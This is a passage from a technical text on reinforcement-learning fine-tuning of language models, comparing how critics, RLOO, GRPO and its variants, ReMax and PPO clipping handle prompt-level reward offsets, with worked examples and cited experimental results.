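Yang and colleagues report a much larger difference. They measured explained variance, which is

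1 − Var(R − V)/Var(R).

The critic's explained variance equals 1 if it predicts every reward exactly and 0 if it predicts a constant. Without warm-up, explained variance started at −33.6, so the variance of the critic's errors was almost 35 times the variance of the rewards. It was negative in 30 of the 58 recorded steps. In a separate run, with a warmed-up critic, it was never negative and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

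These two runs also differed in their tasks, starting policies and reward functions, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of warm-up. It does suggest that a critic can adapt quickly to a new reward scale. The critic had trained on tasks that rewarded only complete success, and it needed just two more batches before the policy began training with rewards for partial success.

A developer can also make the critic's task easier by subtracting a constant from the rewards. Naik, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Centering*, studied problems in which an agent acts forever, where every state's value includes the average reward divided by 1 − γ. In an example with three states, an average reward of 1 and γ = 0.99, the values are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. A 1% error in any of them is about as large as the differences between them. Subtracting the average reward at each step changes the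 values to 1.01, −1.01 and −0.01, so the network mainly has to learn the differences.

Naik and colleagues also added constants between −8 and +8 to the rewards in a queue-management problem. The choice of constant strongly affected how fast performance improved with standard Q-learning, which learns the value of each action, but made little difference with centring.

Naik and colleagues warn that their method does not apply directly to tasks that end, because subtracting a constant at every step can change which policy is best. In RLHF, doing so would reward or penalise longer responses. Subtracting a constant once from the final score is safe, since each response receives only one score. In the example batch, adding 3.26 to every score changes the expected rewards from −1.83 and −4.69 to +1.43 and −1.43. A critic that starts at zero is then initially as good a baseline as the batch mean,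 but the gap of 2.865 between the categories remains.

Qi and colleagues restrict the critic's predictions to the range of possible rewards, which makes its task easier and prevents the extreme values that a new head can produce. This requires a known range, which a Bradley–Terry reward model doesn't have. A range chosen from helpfulness prompts alone could exclude every harmlessness score in the example.

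The critic also received information that the policy did not, such as the reference answer to a mathematics problem. The prompt already determines this answer, so the ideal prediction stays the same, but the network can approximate it more easily. A label for the prompt's category might help a critic learn category offsets in the same way, though the experiments did not test this.

### Explained variance can hide what the critic has not learned

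Developers often use explained variance to judge a critic. *EVPO* (2026) reports that the sign of explained variance reliably predicts whether a critic helps or hurts training. A positive value means that the critic's baseline leaves less variance in the advantages than a constant baseline would. But when rewards differ mostly between categories of prompts, a critic can reach a high value by learning only the average reward for each category.

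The four rewards in the example batch have a variance of 2.29. If the critic predicts only the mean of each category, its errors have a variance of 0.24, and the explained variance is 1 − 0.24/2.29 = 0.90. This critic removes the offset, which is useful, but its predictions contain no information about what makes one response better than another. Adding 2.865 to the harmless scores makes the two category means equal, so a critic that predicts only those means would then have an explained variance of zero.

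An explained-variance threshold taken from another task can therefore mislead. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026) trained models to use a search tool and found that assigning advantages to segments of a response began to outperform ordinary PPO once explained variance passed 0.60. In the example batch, a critic reaches 0.60 after learning only 43% of the category gap, which leaves offsets of ±0.82. At that point, the worse helpful response and the better harmless response still have advantages with the wrong sign.

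The values of 0.71 to 0.86 in the terminal experiment may have a similar explanation. Yang and colleagues divide the number of tests that a solution passes by 20, however many tests the task has. The median task has four tests, so its maximum reward is about 0.2, while a task with 20 tests can earn 1. A critic could explain much of the variance just by recognising which tasks have many tests, and the overall figure does not separate this from judging how well the model is solving them.

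Higher explained variance also does not guarantee a better policy. In earlier runs with a 27-billion-parameter model, Yang and colleagues raised the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's. Explained variance rose from −39 to 0.11, but the reward stayed flat. They concluded that the tasks and rewards gave the policy too little information. Qi and colleagues trained on open-ended prompts, with another model grading the responses against a rubric. Showing the rubric to the critic also raised explained variance without improving performance.

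Explained variance also depends on the choice of target. Qi and colleagues found that it quickly approached 1 when the targets included the old critic's own predictions, even though training was unstable. A critic can match such targets without predicting the actual reward.

Explained variance is also unaffected by any error that is the same for every response. If a critic predicted each category's mean plus 3, its explained variance would still be 0.90, but every advantage in the example would be negative.

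The average of R − V within each category directly measures the residual offset. If a batch of 1,024 responses contains 102 harmless ones with the example's rewards, and the critic predicts one value for the whole category, this average has a standard error of about 0.05. That is small enough to detect an offset of −1.43, or even the −0.14 that remains after the critic has learned 90% of the gap.

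## RLOO and GRPO: comparing responses to the same prompt

RLOO and GRPO remove a prompt's reward offset without a critic, which would first have to learn the prompt's reward level. The policy samples K responses to each prompt. All K rewards contain the same offset δ(x), so comparing them with each other removes it. Ahmadian and colleagues brought RLOO to RLHF from a 2019 paper by Kool, van Hoof and Welling. DeepSeek introduced GRPO in 2024 with DeepSeekMath, a language model for mathematics.

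### Exact cancellation

RLOO's baseline for response i is the mean reward of the other K − 1 responses in its group:

Aᵢ = rᵢ − (1/(K − 1)) Σ_{j≠i} rⱼ.

Adding δ(x) to all K rewards raises both rᵢ and the mean of the other rewards by δ(x), so Aᵢ stays the same. The offset cancels in every batch for any K ≥ 2, whereas with a batch-mean baseline it cancels only on average.

The other rewards add up to K r̄ − rᵢ, where r̄ is the mean of the whole group. Therefore

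Aᵢ = rᵢ − (K r̄ − rᵢ)/(K − 1) = (K/(K − 1)) (rᵢ − r̄).

RLOO is equivalent to subtracting the group's mean reward from each response's reward and multiplying the result by K/(K − 1), where K is the number of responses to the prompt. This factor is 2 for two responses and about 1.14 for eight. It corrects for including each response's own reward in the group mean, which would otherwise multiply the expected gradient by 1 − 1/K. With two responses, RLOO's gradient estimate is the pairwise gradient that P3O starts from.

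GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the group's standard deviation:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄)/(s_x + ε), with s_x² = (1/K) Σⱼ (rⱼ − r̄)².

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. An offset shifts rᵢ and r̄ equally, so it cancels in the numerator. It doesn't change the denominator either, because the standard deviation depends only on how far the rewards are from their mean.

Both algorithms are therefore invariant to prompt-level reward offsets. The offset doesn't change the advantages, so it doesn't change any later step that uses them. Lambert's book notes that the two advantages are closely related, and that GRPO-style training mainly differs in where it applies the KL penalty and whether it clips probability ratios as PPO does.

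Rounding can spoil the cancellation. The 16-bit number format bfloat16 can represent only multiples of 1/32 between 4 and 8. Scores of −4.15 and −4.17 both round to −4.15625, so their difference disappears. If we remove the harmlessness offset first, the scores are −1.285 and −1.305, which round to different values. Storing rewards as 32-bit numbers avoids the problem.

### The most likely response as a baseline

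ReMax also compares two responses to the same prompt, but it trains on only one of them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *ReMax*, sample a response y in the usual way and generate a second response ŷ by always taking the most likely next token. The advantage is

A = r(x, y) − r(x, ŷ).

The rewards of the sampled response and ŷ both include the prompt's offset, so subtracting one from the other cancels it. Because ŷ depends only on the prompt and the policy's current parameters, using its reward as a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged.

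The reward of ŷ can differ from the expected reward, which adds a little noise of another kind. Suppose the policy gives the better harmless response 90% of the time. The baseline is then −4.15, so the better response gets an advantage of zero and the worse one gets −1.08. The change in θ has a standard deviation of 0.29, compared with 0.26 if the baseline equaled the expected reward.

Li and colleagues compared ReMax with REINFORCE on HH-RLHF prompts, using a 1.3-billion-parameter model. REINFORCE, which had no baseline, failed to raise the reward, and they attribute this failure to noisy gradients. The plotted rewards lie roughly between −9 and −3, so almost every update would have made the sampled response less likely. The experiment shows that the level of reward can ruin training if it isn't subtracted. But subtracting one constant from all rewards might have fixed this, so the experiment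 doesn't measure the harm from a gap between categories.

### GRPO removes the spread as well

We now add a third prompt to the example batch, with responses that score −4.15 and −4.17. The table shows the size of the advantages, which are positive for the better response and negative for the worse one. GRPO uses ε = 0.0001.

| Prompt | Reward gap | RLOO | Group mean only | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
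| Helpful | 0.87 | ±0.87 | ±0.44 | ±1.00 |
| Harmless | 1.08 | ±1.08 | ±0.54 | ±1.00 |
| Nearly tied | 0.02 | ±0.02 | ±0.01 | ±0.99 |

When two responses have different rewards, each reward lies exactly one standard deviation from their mean, so GRPO gives them advantages of +1 and −1 however large the gap is. (Some programs divide the sum of squares by K − 1 instead of K, which gives ±0.71 for all three prompts.) On the nearly tied prompt, the Bradley–Terry model gives the better response a 50.5% chance of winning. GRPO still gives this prompt the same weight as the harmlessness prompt, where the better response has a 75% chance.

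In half of all groups of two, the policy draws the same response twice and both advantages are zero. On average over all draws, RLOO changes θ by 0.22, 0.27 and 0.005 on the three prompts. The first two figures match the expected gradients from earlier sections. GRPO changes θ by about 0.25 on all three.

The difference also affects the policy that training converges to. Suppose the KL penalty has β = 0.5 and the reference model gives both responses equal probability. The optimal policy under J, the objective RLOO optimizes, gives the better response 85% of the time on the helpfulness prompt, 90% on the harmlessness prompt and 51% on the nearly tied one. GRPO with groups of two converges to about 88% on all three, provided its penalty term has the exact gradient of the KL divergence. Adding an offset to a prompt's rewards changes none of these figures.

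Reward errors are more likely to reverse the order of two responses when their scores are close. If each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1, the two nearly tied responses are ranked in the wrong order about 44% of the time. When that happens, RLOO's advantages are off by about the size of the error, while GRPO makes a full-size update in the wrong direction. On the harmlessness prompt, errors this small almost never reverse the order.

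### Whether a larger spread deserves more weight

If we multiply all rewards for a prompt by a positive number c(x) and then add δ(x), RLOO's advantages are multiplied by c(x), while GRPO's stay the same apart from the effect of ε. The offset δ(x) therefore changes neither algorithm's advantages, but RLOO gives more weight to categories with larger reward spread.

One argument for RLOO is that it preserves the reward gaps between responses to the same prompt, which the preference data determine. Offsets don't affect the Bradley–Terry loss, but the loss penalises a gap that is too large or too small for the annotators' choices. A gap of 1.08, for example, corresponds to a 75% chance that annotators prefer the higher-scoring response.

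However, a reward gap reflects how much annotators agree, not how important the preference is. If nine out of ten annotators prefer one joke to another, and six out of ten prefer a safe medical answer to a risky one, the gaps are 2.20 and 0.41, so RLOO would give the jokes more than five times as much weight. A reward model can also be overconfident in one category, which widens the gaps there. A developer who wants to weight categories equally therefore has some reason to divide rewards by their standard deviation. GRPO does this separately for each prompt, but using one standard deviation per category would preserve the difference between a clear preference and a near tie.

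The rewards within a prompt's groups also move closer together during training, as the policy learns to avoid bad responses. RLOO's updates then shrink, while GRPO's stay at nearly full size as long as the rewards differ at all.

### Nearly equal rewards and identical rewards

When all responses in a group get similar rewards, the standard deviation approaches zero, and the factor by which GRPO multiplies reward differences grows without limit. On the nearly tied prompt, the worse response is 0.01 below the group mean, and GRPO multiplies this difference by about 99 to get an advantage of −0.99. Hu and colleagues warn that the advantage explodes in such groups, but it is bounded. The squares of a group's standardised advantages add up to at most K, so no advantage can exceed √(K − 1), which is 2.65 for eight responses.

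When the rewards are exactly equal, the numerator is zero, so every advantage is zero. As the gap between two responses' rewards shrinks, their GRPO advantages stay near ±1 until the gap is very small, then drop abruptly. With ε = 0.0001, the advantages are ±0.99 at a gap of 0.02 and ±0.5 at a gap of 0.0002. Learned reward models rarely give two different texts exactly the same score, so near ties are the main concern in RLHF. Programs that check answers, however, produce many exact ties.

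Dr. GRPO, a 2025 variant, subtracts the group mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Its advantages are those in the table's "Group mean only" column, which equal RLOO's multiplied by (K − 1)/K. Liu and colleagues explain the change as a response to difficulty bias. When a policy solves nearly all or nearly none of its attempts at a problem, the standard deviation is small, so dividing by it magnifies that problem's updates. With rewards of 0 and 1 and a success rate p, the standard deviation in a large group is √(p(1 − p)). This is 0.50 for a problem that the policy solves half the time and 0.10 for one that it solves 1% or 99% of the time. GRPO's division by the standard deviation therefore increases the weight of the very easy and very hard problems fivefold relative to the half-solved one.

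Dr. GRPO also drops the averaging of the loss over each response's tokens in GRPO's original objective, because it gives short correct answers larger updates per token and penalizes long wrong answers too little. With the methods in the previous sections, dividing by length turned a residual offset into a preference for short or long answers. Group baselines remove that offset, so any remaining length bias comes from real differences between the rewards.

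Neither RLOO nor Dr. GRPO can learn from a group of responses with identical rewards. If the policy solves a problem 5% of the time, all the attempts in a group of eight fail about 66% of the time. These groups don't bias RLOO's gradient estimate, because groups with mixed results compensate for them on average, but they do waste samples. Some implementations discard these groups and sample new ones.

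Chang, Wu and Chang (2026), in *BV-Blend*, use past rewards to fill the gap. Their method sorts prompts into clusters by meaning and keeps a running mean and variance of the rewards in each cluster. The baseline is then

b = w · (cluster's past mean) + (1 − w) · (group mean),

and the method blends the two variances in the same way. The weight w is close to 1 when the cluster's past mean is reliable. A group in which every attempt fails now gets negative advantages if similar problems have sometimes gone well. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on 45,000 mathematics problems, Chang and colleagues report an average of 51.7 on mathematics benchmarks, compared with 45.5 for their own GRPO run.

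With this remedy, offsets no longer cancel exactly, because the cluster's past mean comes from other prompts. A share w of the difference between the prompt's offset and the cluster's average offset stays in the advantage. If every cluster contains only one category, a category offset still cancels once the running mean fully reflects it. But prompts with similar meanings can belong to different categories, such as a question about how doctors treat a poisoning and a request for help with one. Chang and colleagues trained only with an answer checker, so their rewards had no reward-model offsets.

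### A group mean with a batch standard deviation

The second variant of REINFORCE++ subtracts the group mean and then divides by the batch's standard deviation, which removes the offset but keeps the differences in spread between prompts. In the original example batch, the advantages are ±0.89 and ±1.10. These are in the same ratio as the reward gaps, so the prompts have the same relative weights as in RLOO.

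Adding the nearly tied prompt lowers the batch's standard deviation from 0.49 to 0.40. The advantages become ±1.09, ±1.35 and ±0.02, so the first two prompts get larger updates while the nearly tied prompt's advantages stay near zero. The size of a step still depends on which prompts share the batch, but the same scaling applies to every prompt in the batch, so no category gains weight relative to another. Prompt-level offsets don't affect this scaling.

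Hu and colleagues support this choice with a proof that GRPO's advantage is biased. They model each reward in a group as the prompt's expected reward plus independent normal noise with variance σ². For a response whose own noise is e, the average squared standard deviation of its group is

((K − 1)/K²) · [(K − 1)σ² + e²].

An unusually high or low reward thus increases its own denominator, so its advantage is no longer proportional to e. The bias disappears as K grows. But even with an infinitely large group, GRPO would still divide each prompt's gradient by that prompt's standard deviation, and this reweighting matters more than the bias for the balance between categories. The introduction to their paper also lists RLOO among the biased methods, but the proof depends on the denominator, which RLOO doesn't have. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) describes RLOO's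 advantage estimate as unbiased.

The variant had the highest average in Hu and colleagues' experiment with Python tools, which started from the pretrained 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. The table breaks that average down into scores on five sets of competition problems. Each score is the percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts at each problem.

| Algorithm | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | HMMT 2025 | HMMT 2024 | CMIMC | Average |
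|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 31.66 | 21.87 | 16.97 | 17.70 | 24.68 | 22.58 |
| PPO | 30.20 | 21.66 | 15.00 | 18.43 | 23.95 | 21.85 |
| REINFORCE++ with group baseline | 30.83 | 27.18 | 17.91 | 18.95 | 25.62 | 24.10 |

About 70% of the lead over GRPO comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The lead is 0.6 points on the other four sets together, and GRPO is ahead on AIME 2024. The new variant also uses a different KL penalty estimator, which Hu and colleagues consider more stable than GRPO's, so the standard deviation alone may not explain the difference in the table.

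The comparison by Liu and colleagues is cleaner in this respect because they used no KL penalty and changed only the denominator. The batch's standard deviation also did better than the group's in their experiments. They started with pretrained Qwen3 models, trained them separately on 5,000 easy problems and on 5,000 problems from a larger set, skewed towards the difficult ones, and tracked accuracy on six benchmarks.

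They attribute the improvement to smaller gradients, which prevent excessive updates. But the advantages don't get smaller overall, because dividing by the batch's standard deviation gives them a mean square of 1. With GRPO, the mean square is 1 in groups with mixed results and zero in the rest, so the overall mean square is lower.

Dividing by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's changes how the weight is distributed. Suppose half the groups have four correct answers out of eight and the other half have seven. Under GRPO, a wrong answer gets −1 in the first kind of group and −2.65 in the second. With the batch's standard deviation, it gets −1.18 and −2.06. Weight moves from problems the policy usually solves to problems where its success is uncertain, which is a plausible reason for the better results.

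Liu and colleagues combined this rule with token-level loss aggregation in a method they call Lite PPO. On pretrained models, it outperformed both GRPO and DAPO. DAPO is a more complex variant of GRPO that, among other changes, discards groups whose answers are all correct or all wrong. Hu and colleagues cite this result as third-party validation, but Jian Hu is an author of both papers, so the validation is not fully independent.

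They also found that the results depended on the scale of the rewards when they computed both the mean and the standard deviation over the batch. This is harder to explain. If a larger scale only stretches and shifts the rewards, whitening cancels the change, and without a KL penalty the scale affects nothing else. The difference may come from another part of the program or from variation between runs.

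### Equal advantages, unequal gradients

GRPO removes both the offset and the spread, so one might expect it to treat all categories alike. Wu, Samanta and colleagues (2025) provide a good test of this in *Imbalanced Gradients in RL Post-Training of Multi-Task LLMs*. They trained two instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 models and one Llama 3.2 model using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. A program gave each response 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a wrong answer in the right format, and 0 otherwise.

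One set of runs mixed programming, a number puzzle called Countdown, mathematics problems from the MATH dataset, and questions about financial tables. Another mixed basic arithmetic, MATH, and the harder DeepScaleR mathematics dataset. Each task was equally likely to supply a prompt, regardless of the size of its dataset.

With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the squared norm of the programming gradient was up to 15 times that of the MATH gradient. In the all-mathematics runs, the squared norm for arithmetic was up to 33 times that of the other tasks, so its gradient was up to 5.7 times as long. Wu and colleagues estimated the squared norms from the product of gradients from two independent halves of a batch. The noise in the two halves cancels on average, so the result describes the expected gradient. They used only the network's last attention block to save computation.

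Larger gradients did not correspond to larger gains. Wu and colleagues defined the gain at a training step as the average reward over a number of steps after it minus the average over the same number of steps before it. Programming had the largest gradient throughout but one of the smallest gains. Arithmetic had the smallest gain in the second half of training, while its gradient remained the largest.

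They also tried sampling tasks more often when their gradients were larger, with a minimum share of 10% per task. This lowered average accuracy in five of six comparisons, though it should have raised it if gradient size were a good guide to possible improvement. For the 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics, the average fell from 69.67% to 66.00%.

Wu and colleagues concluded that inherent differences between tasks cause the imbalance. Advantages don't explain it. Larger advantages tended to come with larger gradients within one task, but the same average size of advantage could produce very different gradients in different tasks. They also found no consistent relation between gradients and reward, prompt length or response length.

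The gradient also depends on the score function, which no baseline or rescaling of rewards equalises. Similarity between prompts may matter as well. The average of 100 per-prompt gradients of equal length has a squared norm 100 times smaller if they are at right angles to each other than if they all point the same way. Arithmetic problems resemble one another more than competition problems do, so their gradients may point in more similar directions and have a larger average. Wu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

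The study confirms that neither cancelling offsets nor equalising the spread makes categories equal. It provides less evidence about whether they should be equal. Average accuracy fell when the sampling experiment made the imbalance worse, but no experiment reduced the imbalance to see whether accuracy would rise. In RLHF, a category can therefore still dominate training under GRPO, and a developer who sees this happen can't infer that a reward offset is the cause.

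### The objection that group methods overfit

Hu and colleagues object that a group baseline teaches the policy to beat its own other answers, and so to overfit to individual prompts. This objection is weak for RLOO and Dr. GRPO, because their baselines don't change the direction of the expected gradient. It is stronger for GRPO. With two responses, GRPO's advantage depends only on which one has the higher reward, regardless of the margin, so the policy does learn to beat its own other answers.

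GRPO also continues to make relatively large updates on prompts where the policy almost always succeeds. In the same setting as before, with rewards of 0 and 1, large groups and one policy parameter per prompt, GRPO's expected update at a 95% success rate is 44% of its maximum, while Dr. GRPO's is 19% of its own.

The most striking evidence comes from Hu and colleagues, who trained on only 30 problems, from AIME 2024, and evaluated on AIME 2025. GRPO reached 95.0% on the training problems and 0.0% on the new ones with one attempt each, while REINFORCE++ reached 71.0% and 2.5%. With 16 attempts per new problem, success rates were 0.4% for GRPO and 40.0% for REINFORCE++.

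This test has several limitations. Solving just one of the 30 problems would give 3.3%, so the 0.4% figure makes sense only as an average over many sets of attempts. GRPO had also fitted the training problems more closely, and comparing the methods at equal training accuracy would separate faster learning from worse generalisation. The paper is also inconsistent about whether REINFORCE++ subtracted the batch mean or the group mean here. If it subtracted the group mean, the test is evidence only against GRPO's division by the standard deviation.

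With more training data, the differences are smaller. Hu and colleagues trained a mathematics model on the MATH dataset. REINFORCE++ led by 2.1 points on AIME 2024 and 1.3 points on AMC 2023, while GRPO led by 1.0 point on held-out MATH problems. On logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth, REINFORCE++ averaged 62.1 and GRPO averaged 55.7. GRPO was competitive on puzzles with two or three people but fell far behind on those with eight. Hu and colleagues also cite ScaleRL, a study with experiments on the scale of 16,000 GPU-hours, which found batch-level normalisation only slightly better than GRPO's. On balance, the evidence favours replacing the group's standard deviation but gives no good reason to give up the group mean.

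### The cost of several responses per prompt

A group baseline saves the memory a critic would use, but it requires sampling more responses. PPO may need four models in memory: the policy, the reference model, the reward model and the critic. Li and colleagues estimate that removing the critic cuts memory use by about half, and they trained a 7-billion-parameter model 2.1 times as fast with ReMax as with PPO. ReMax samples a second response to each prompt only to compute its baseline, whereas RLOO and GRPO train on all K responses.

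Ahmadian and colleagues measured how well RLOO uses the K responses to each prompt by comparing it with RAFT, which fine-tunes the policy only on the best of them. RAFT is also unaffected by offsets, because an offset doesn't change which response is best. With two responses per prompt, RLOO roughly matched or beat RAFT with four. Doubling K raised RLOO's win rate only from 61.3% to 61.9%, averaged over their three combinations of model and dataset.

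They also added random noise to the reward model's scores. Training rewards fell under both methods, and fell further under RAFT when the noise was strong. Noise shared by all responses to a prompt would have cancelled under both methods, so the noise must have differed between responses, and group baselines do not correct errors of that kind.

RLOO's win rates were 10 to 32 points higher than PPO's in the same experiments. This gap is weak evidence about critics and offsets, because something else had probably gone wrong in the PPO runs. With the Llama model on HH-RLHF, PPO's answers averaged only 16.5 tokens, compared with about 60 for RLOO.

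Small groups give noisy baselines. The mean of the K − 1 other rewards has variance σ²/(K − 1), where σ² is the variance of rewards for that prompt. For the harmlessness prompt, σ² is 0.29, so a group of two adds 0.29 to the variance of the advantage and a group of eight adds 0.04. The batch mean instead adds the squared residual offset, which is 2.05 when the two categories have equal shares. When the category gap is this large, even one other response is a much better baseline than the batch mean.

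The benefit is greatest for a rare category. Suppose 1% of prompts are harmlessness prompts, and a batch contains eight responses to such prompts, all affecting the same parameter θ. The expected change in θ is 0.27. The standard deviation of that change is 0.50 with a batch-mean baseline and eight different prompts. With RLOO, it is 0.14 for four prompts with two responses each and 0.05 for one prompt with eight responses.

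Real prompts differ more than this, so concentrating the samples on fewer of them can leave out some kinds of prompt entirely. A batch of 1,024 responses in groups of eight covers only 128 prompts. If 1% of prompts are harmlessness prompts, about 28% of such batches contain none, whereas a batch of 1,024 separate prompts almost always contains some. Groups of two or four cover more prompts and still cancel the offset exactly.

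## How clipping and repeated updates turn offset noise into bias

An offset that leaves the expected gradient unchanged can still change the trained policy, because training programs reuse samples, limit how far an update can go, rescale the steps, and draw each new batch from the policy that the last noisy update produced. Each of these can turn noise that averages to zero into a systematic change in the policy.

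### PPO's clipped objective

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, designed PPO to make several passes of updates over the same batch. After the first update, the policy π differs from the policy π_old that produced the samples, so PPO weights each response by the probability ratio ρ = π(y|x)/π_old(y|x). It maximises

E_old[min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)A)],

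where E_old averages over responses from π_old, and clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest limit. With ε = 0.2, a response with a positive advantage stops gaining once its probability has risen by 20%. One with a negative advantage stops losing once its probability has fallen by 20%. Ratios that have moved the wrong way stay unclipped, so later updates can still correct them.

To isolate the offset, treat each response as a single action. Without clipping, a residual offset d adds

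E_old[ρd] = d Σ_y π_old(y|x) · π(y|x)/π_old(y|x) = d Σ_y π(y|x) = d.

This is constant however far π has moved from π_old, so it has no gradient. With clipping, it is no longer constant. Suppose d is large enough to give every response to the prompt an advantage with the same sign as d, as happens in the example batch with a batch-mean baseline. The offset then adds

d − d · E_old[max(ρ − 1 − ε, 0)] if d > 0,

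d − |d| · E_old[max(1 − ε − ρ, 0)] if d < 0.

The subtracted term penalises raising a response's probability by more than 20% in a high-scoring category and lowering it by more than 20% in a low-scoring one. The strength of the penalty depends on the size of the offset, not its sign, so both categories learn more slowly than they would under the unclipped objective. This is evidence against the claim that the high-scoring category dominates.

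The penalty is zero at the first update on each batch, when every ratio is 1. Schulman and colleagues point out that the clipped and unclipped objectives agree to first order at that point, so training with only one update per batch avoids the penalty. The derivation averages over all possible responses, whereas PPO for language models clips the ratio of each token. The same argument applies to the next token given the text before it, as long as the offset in that token's advantage doesn't depend on later tokens.

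Compared with clipped training without an offset, the effect is less uniform, because the offset also changes which clipping limit applies. Suppose the better response to the helpfulness prompt starts at 10% probability. Without an offset, one batch can raise it to 28%, because the worse response has a negative advantage and can lose a fifth of its probability, but the pull beyond 12% is only a tenth as strong. With the positive offset, both advantages are positive, so the better response stops at 12%. On the harmlessness prompt, where the offset is negative, the pull stays at full strength up to 28%.

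If the better response is already common, the order reverses. When its probability starts at 90%, the negative offset stops it at 92%, while the positive offset sets no limit below 100%.

### One sampled response at a time

These figures average over both responses before each update, which is roughly right for a behaviour that many prompts in a batch share. But a single prompt often contributes only one response, and the update then depends on which response the policy sampled.

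Suppose the program keeps updating until the sampled response's probability reaches its clipping limit, here a 20% change. Without an offset, drawing the better response raises its probability by 20% and drawing the worse one lowers its probability by 20%, so either draw improves the policy. With a large positive offset, the program raises the probability of whichever response the policy drew, even the worse one. A large negative offset makes it lower that probability, even for the better one. The better response still has the higher advantage, but if both responses would reach the same limit, their probabilities change by the same percentage when drawn.

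The table shows the average probability of the better response after such an update.

| Starting probability | No residual offset | Large positive offset | Large negative offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 42% | 22% | 38% |
| 50% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 70% | 82% | 78% | 62% |

With a positive offset, the more common response becomes more common on average, whether it is better or worse. With a negative offset, the policy moves towards an even split between the responses. These changes are a bias, so they accumulate over repeated batches instead of cancelling.

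This is an extreme case. If the updates stop well before either limit, the response with the larger advantage moves the policy further, and the average change again follows the expected gradient. Smaller or fewer updates per batch therefore reduce the bias.

Removing both clipping and the KL penalty can be worse. Schulman and colleagues compared versions of PPO on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with clipping at ε = 0.2 and −0.39 with neither clipping nor a KL penalty.

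### Clipping and entropy in language models

In *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) studied how clipping changes a policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability over more tokens. They split the change in entropy into a part that would occur without clipping and a part from each clipping limit. If all advantages are equal, the first part is zero, so any change in entropy comes from clipping.

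They prove that, with high probability, the upper limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it in a simplified model where one token has nearly all the probability. A 95% probability cannot grow by 20% of its value, so the upper limit only restricts rarer tokens. The assumption of one dominant token fits many positions in real text. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, the most likely token had at least 90% probability at 78% of positions before training and at 92% after 360 steps.

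The upper clipping limit applies only when the advantage is positive, and the lower limit only when it is negative. A large positive residual offset should therefore make answers in its category less varied, and a large negative one should make them more varied. The two-response table has the same pattern.

Park and colleagues trained models on random rewards, which, like offsets, are unrelated to answer quality. They did not test offsets themselves. With both clipping limits at 20%, entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models because the upper limit had the stronger effect. To check each limit's effect under AdamW, they copied a model after one update and changed only the clipping in the next. The upper limit lowered entropy by about 0.0016, and the lower limit raised it by about 0.0005.

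A category offset has the same sign whenever the category appears, unlike a random reward, which can be high for one response and low for the next. The two clipping limits would then affect different categories, so a single entropy figure for the whole batch could hide their effects.

Lower entropy also doesn't necessarily mean worse answers. In mathematics training with real rewards, Park and colleagues removed the upper limit for a 7-billion-parameter model. The share of problems it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose from 53.5% to 58.5%, but its average accuracy stayed at about 38%.

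### Old samples without a probability ratio

Some programs train on responses from an older policy without using probability ratios. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) shows that a baseline then affects the expected gradient, because the score function averages to zero only over responses from the current policy. If the samples come from an older policy μ, a residual offset d adds

d E_μ[∇log π(y|x)] = −d ∇KL(μ ‖ π).

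A positive offset pulls the policy back towards μ, and a negative one pushes it further away. The paper attributes the pull towards μ to a negative baseline, which is equivalent to a positive offset.

Suppose the older policy gave each response to the harmlessness prompt half the time, and the current policy gives the better one with probability p. The rewards contribute 0.27 to the expected gradient, and the residual offset of −1.43 adds 1.43 · (p − ½). If noise has pushed p below 31%, the total is negative, so further updates on the same samples keep making the better response less likely. On a helpfulness prompt, the positive offset holds the policy near the older one, and the probability of the better response settles at about 65% until new samples arrive.

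### How early draws can lock in a response

Even with only one update per batch, each update changes which responses the policy is likely to draw next. On the helpfulness prompt, the worse response has an advantage of +1.00. If the policy draws it and takes a step with a learning rate of 1, the probability of the better response falls from 50% to about 38%. The policy then has a 62% chance of drawing the worse response again, which would lower the better response's probability to 29%. With the baseline held at −3.26, there is a 22% chance that the first three draws are all the worse response, which would lower that probability to 24%.

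On the harmlessness prompt, drawing the better response wrongly lowers its probability from 50% to 39%. This makes the policy less likely to draw it again, so three such draws in a row happen only about 5% of the time.

*Beyond variance reduction* measures how often an unlucky start locks a policy into the worse action in simple choice problems. In one test, a policy trained with natural policy gradient chose between two actions with rewards of 1 and 0, and the baseline was −1. The advantages were therefore 2 and 1 times the reward gap, close to the 2.1 and 1.1 times on the helpfulness prompt. The test used three step sizes, with 100 runs of 200 steps at each. The policy settled on the worse action in 5% of runs at the smallest step size, 14% at the middle one and 22% at the largest.

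The paper also proves that, in this problem, the policy converges in probability to the better action if the baseline is within one reward gap of its minimum-variance value. If the baseline is more than one reward gap below that value, the policy may settle permanently on the worse action. On the helpfulness prompt, the batch mean starts about 1.6 reward gaps below the minimum-variance value.

Another test used rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, with a starting policy that chose the best action 0.6% of the time. Some of the 15 runs settled on the second-best action when the baseline was ½ below the minimum-variance one, but all 15 reached the best action when it was ½ above. A baseline between the two highest rewards is particularly safe, but in the example batch no single baseline lies between the better and worse rewards of both prompts.

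The effect also appeared in a maze of four rooms, where the best goal was in the room furthest from the start. With the baseline set 1 below the minimum-variance value, the agent got stuck on a policy that reached no goal in time. Higher baselines gave better returns and more varied behaviour, although the policies did not fully converge.

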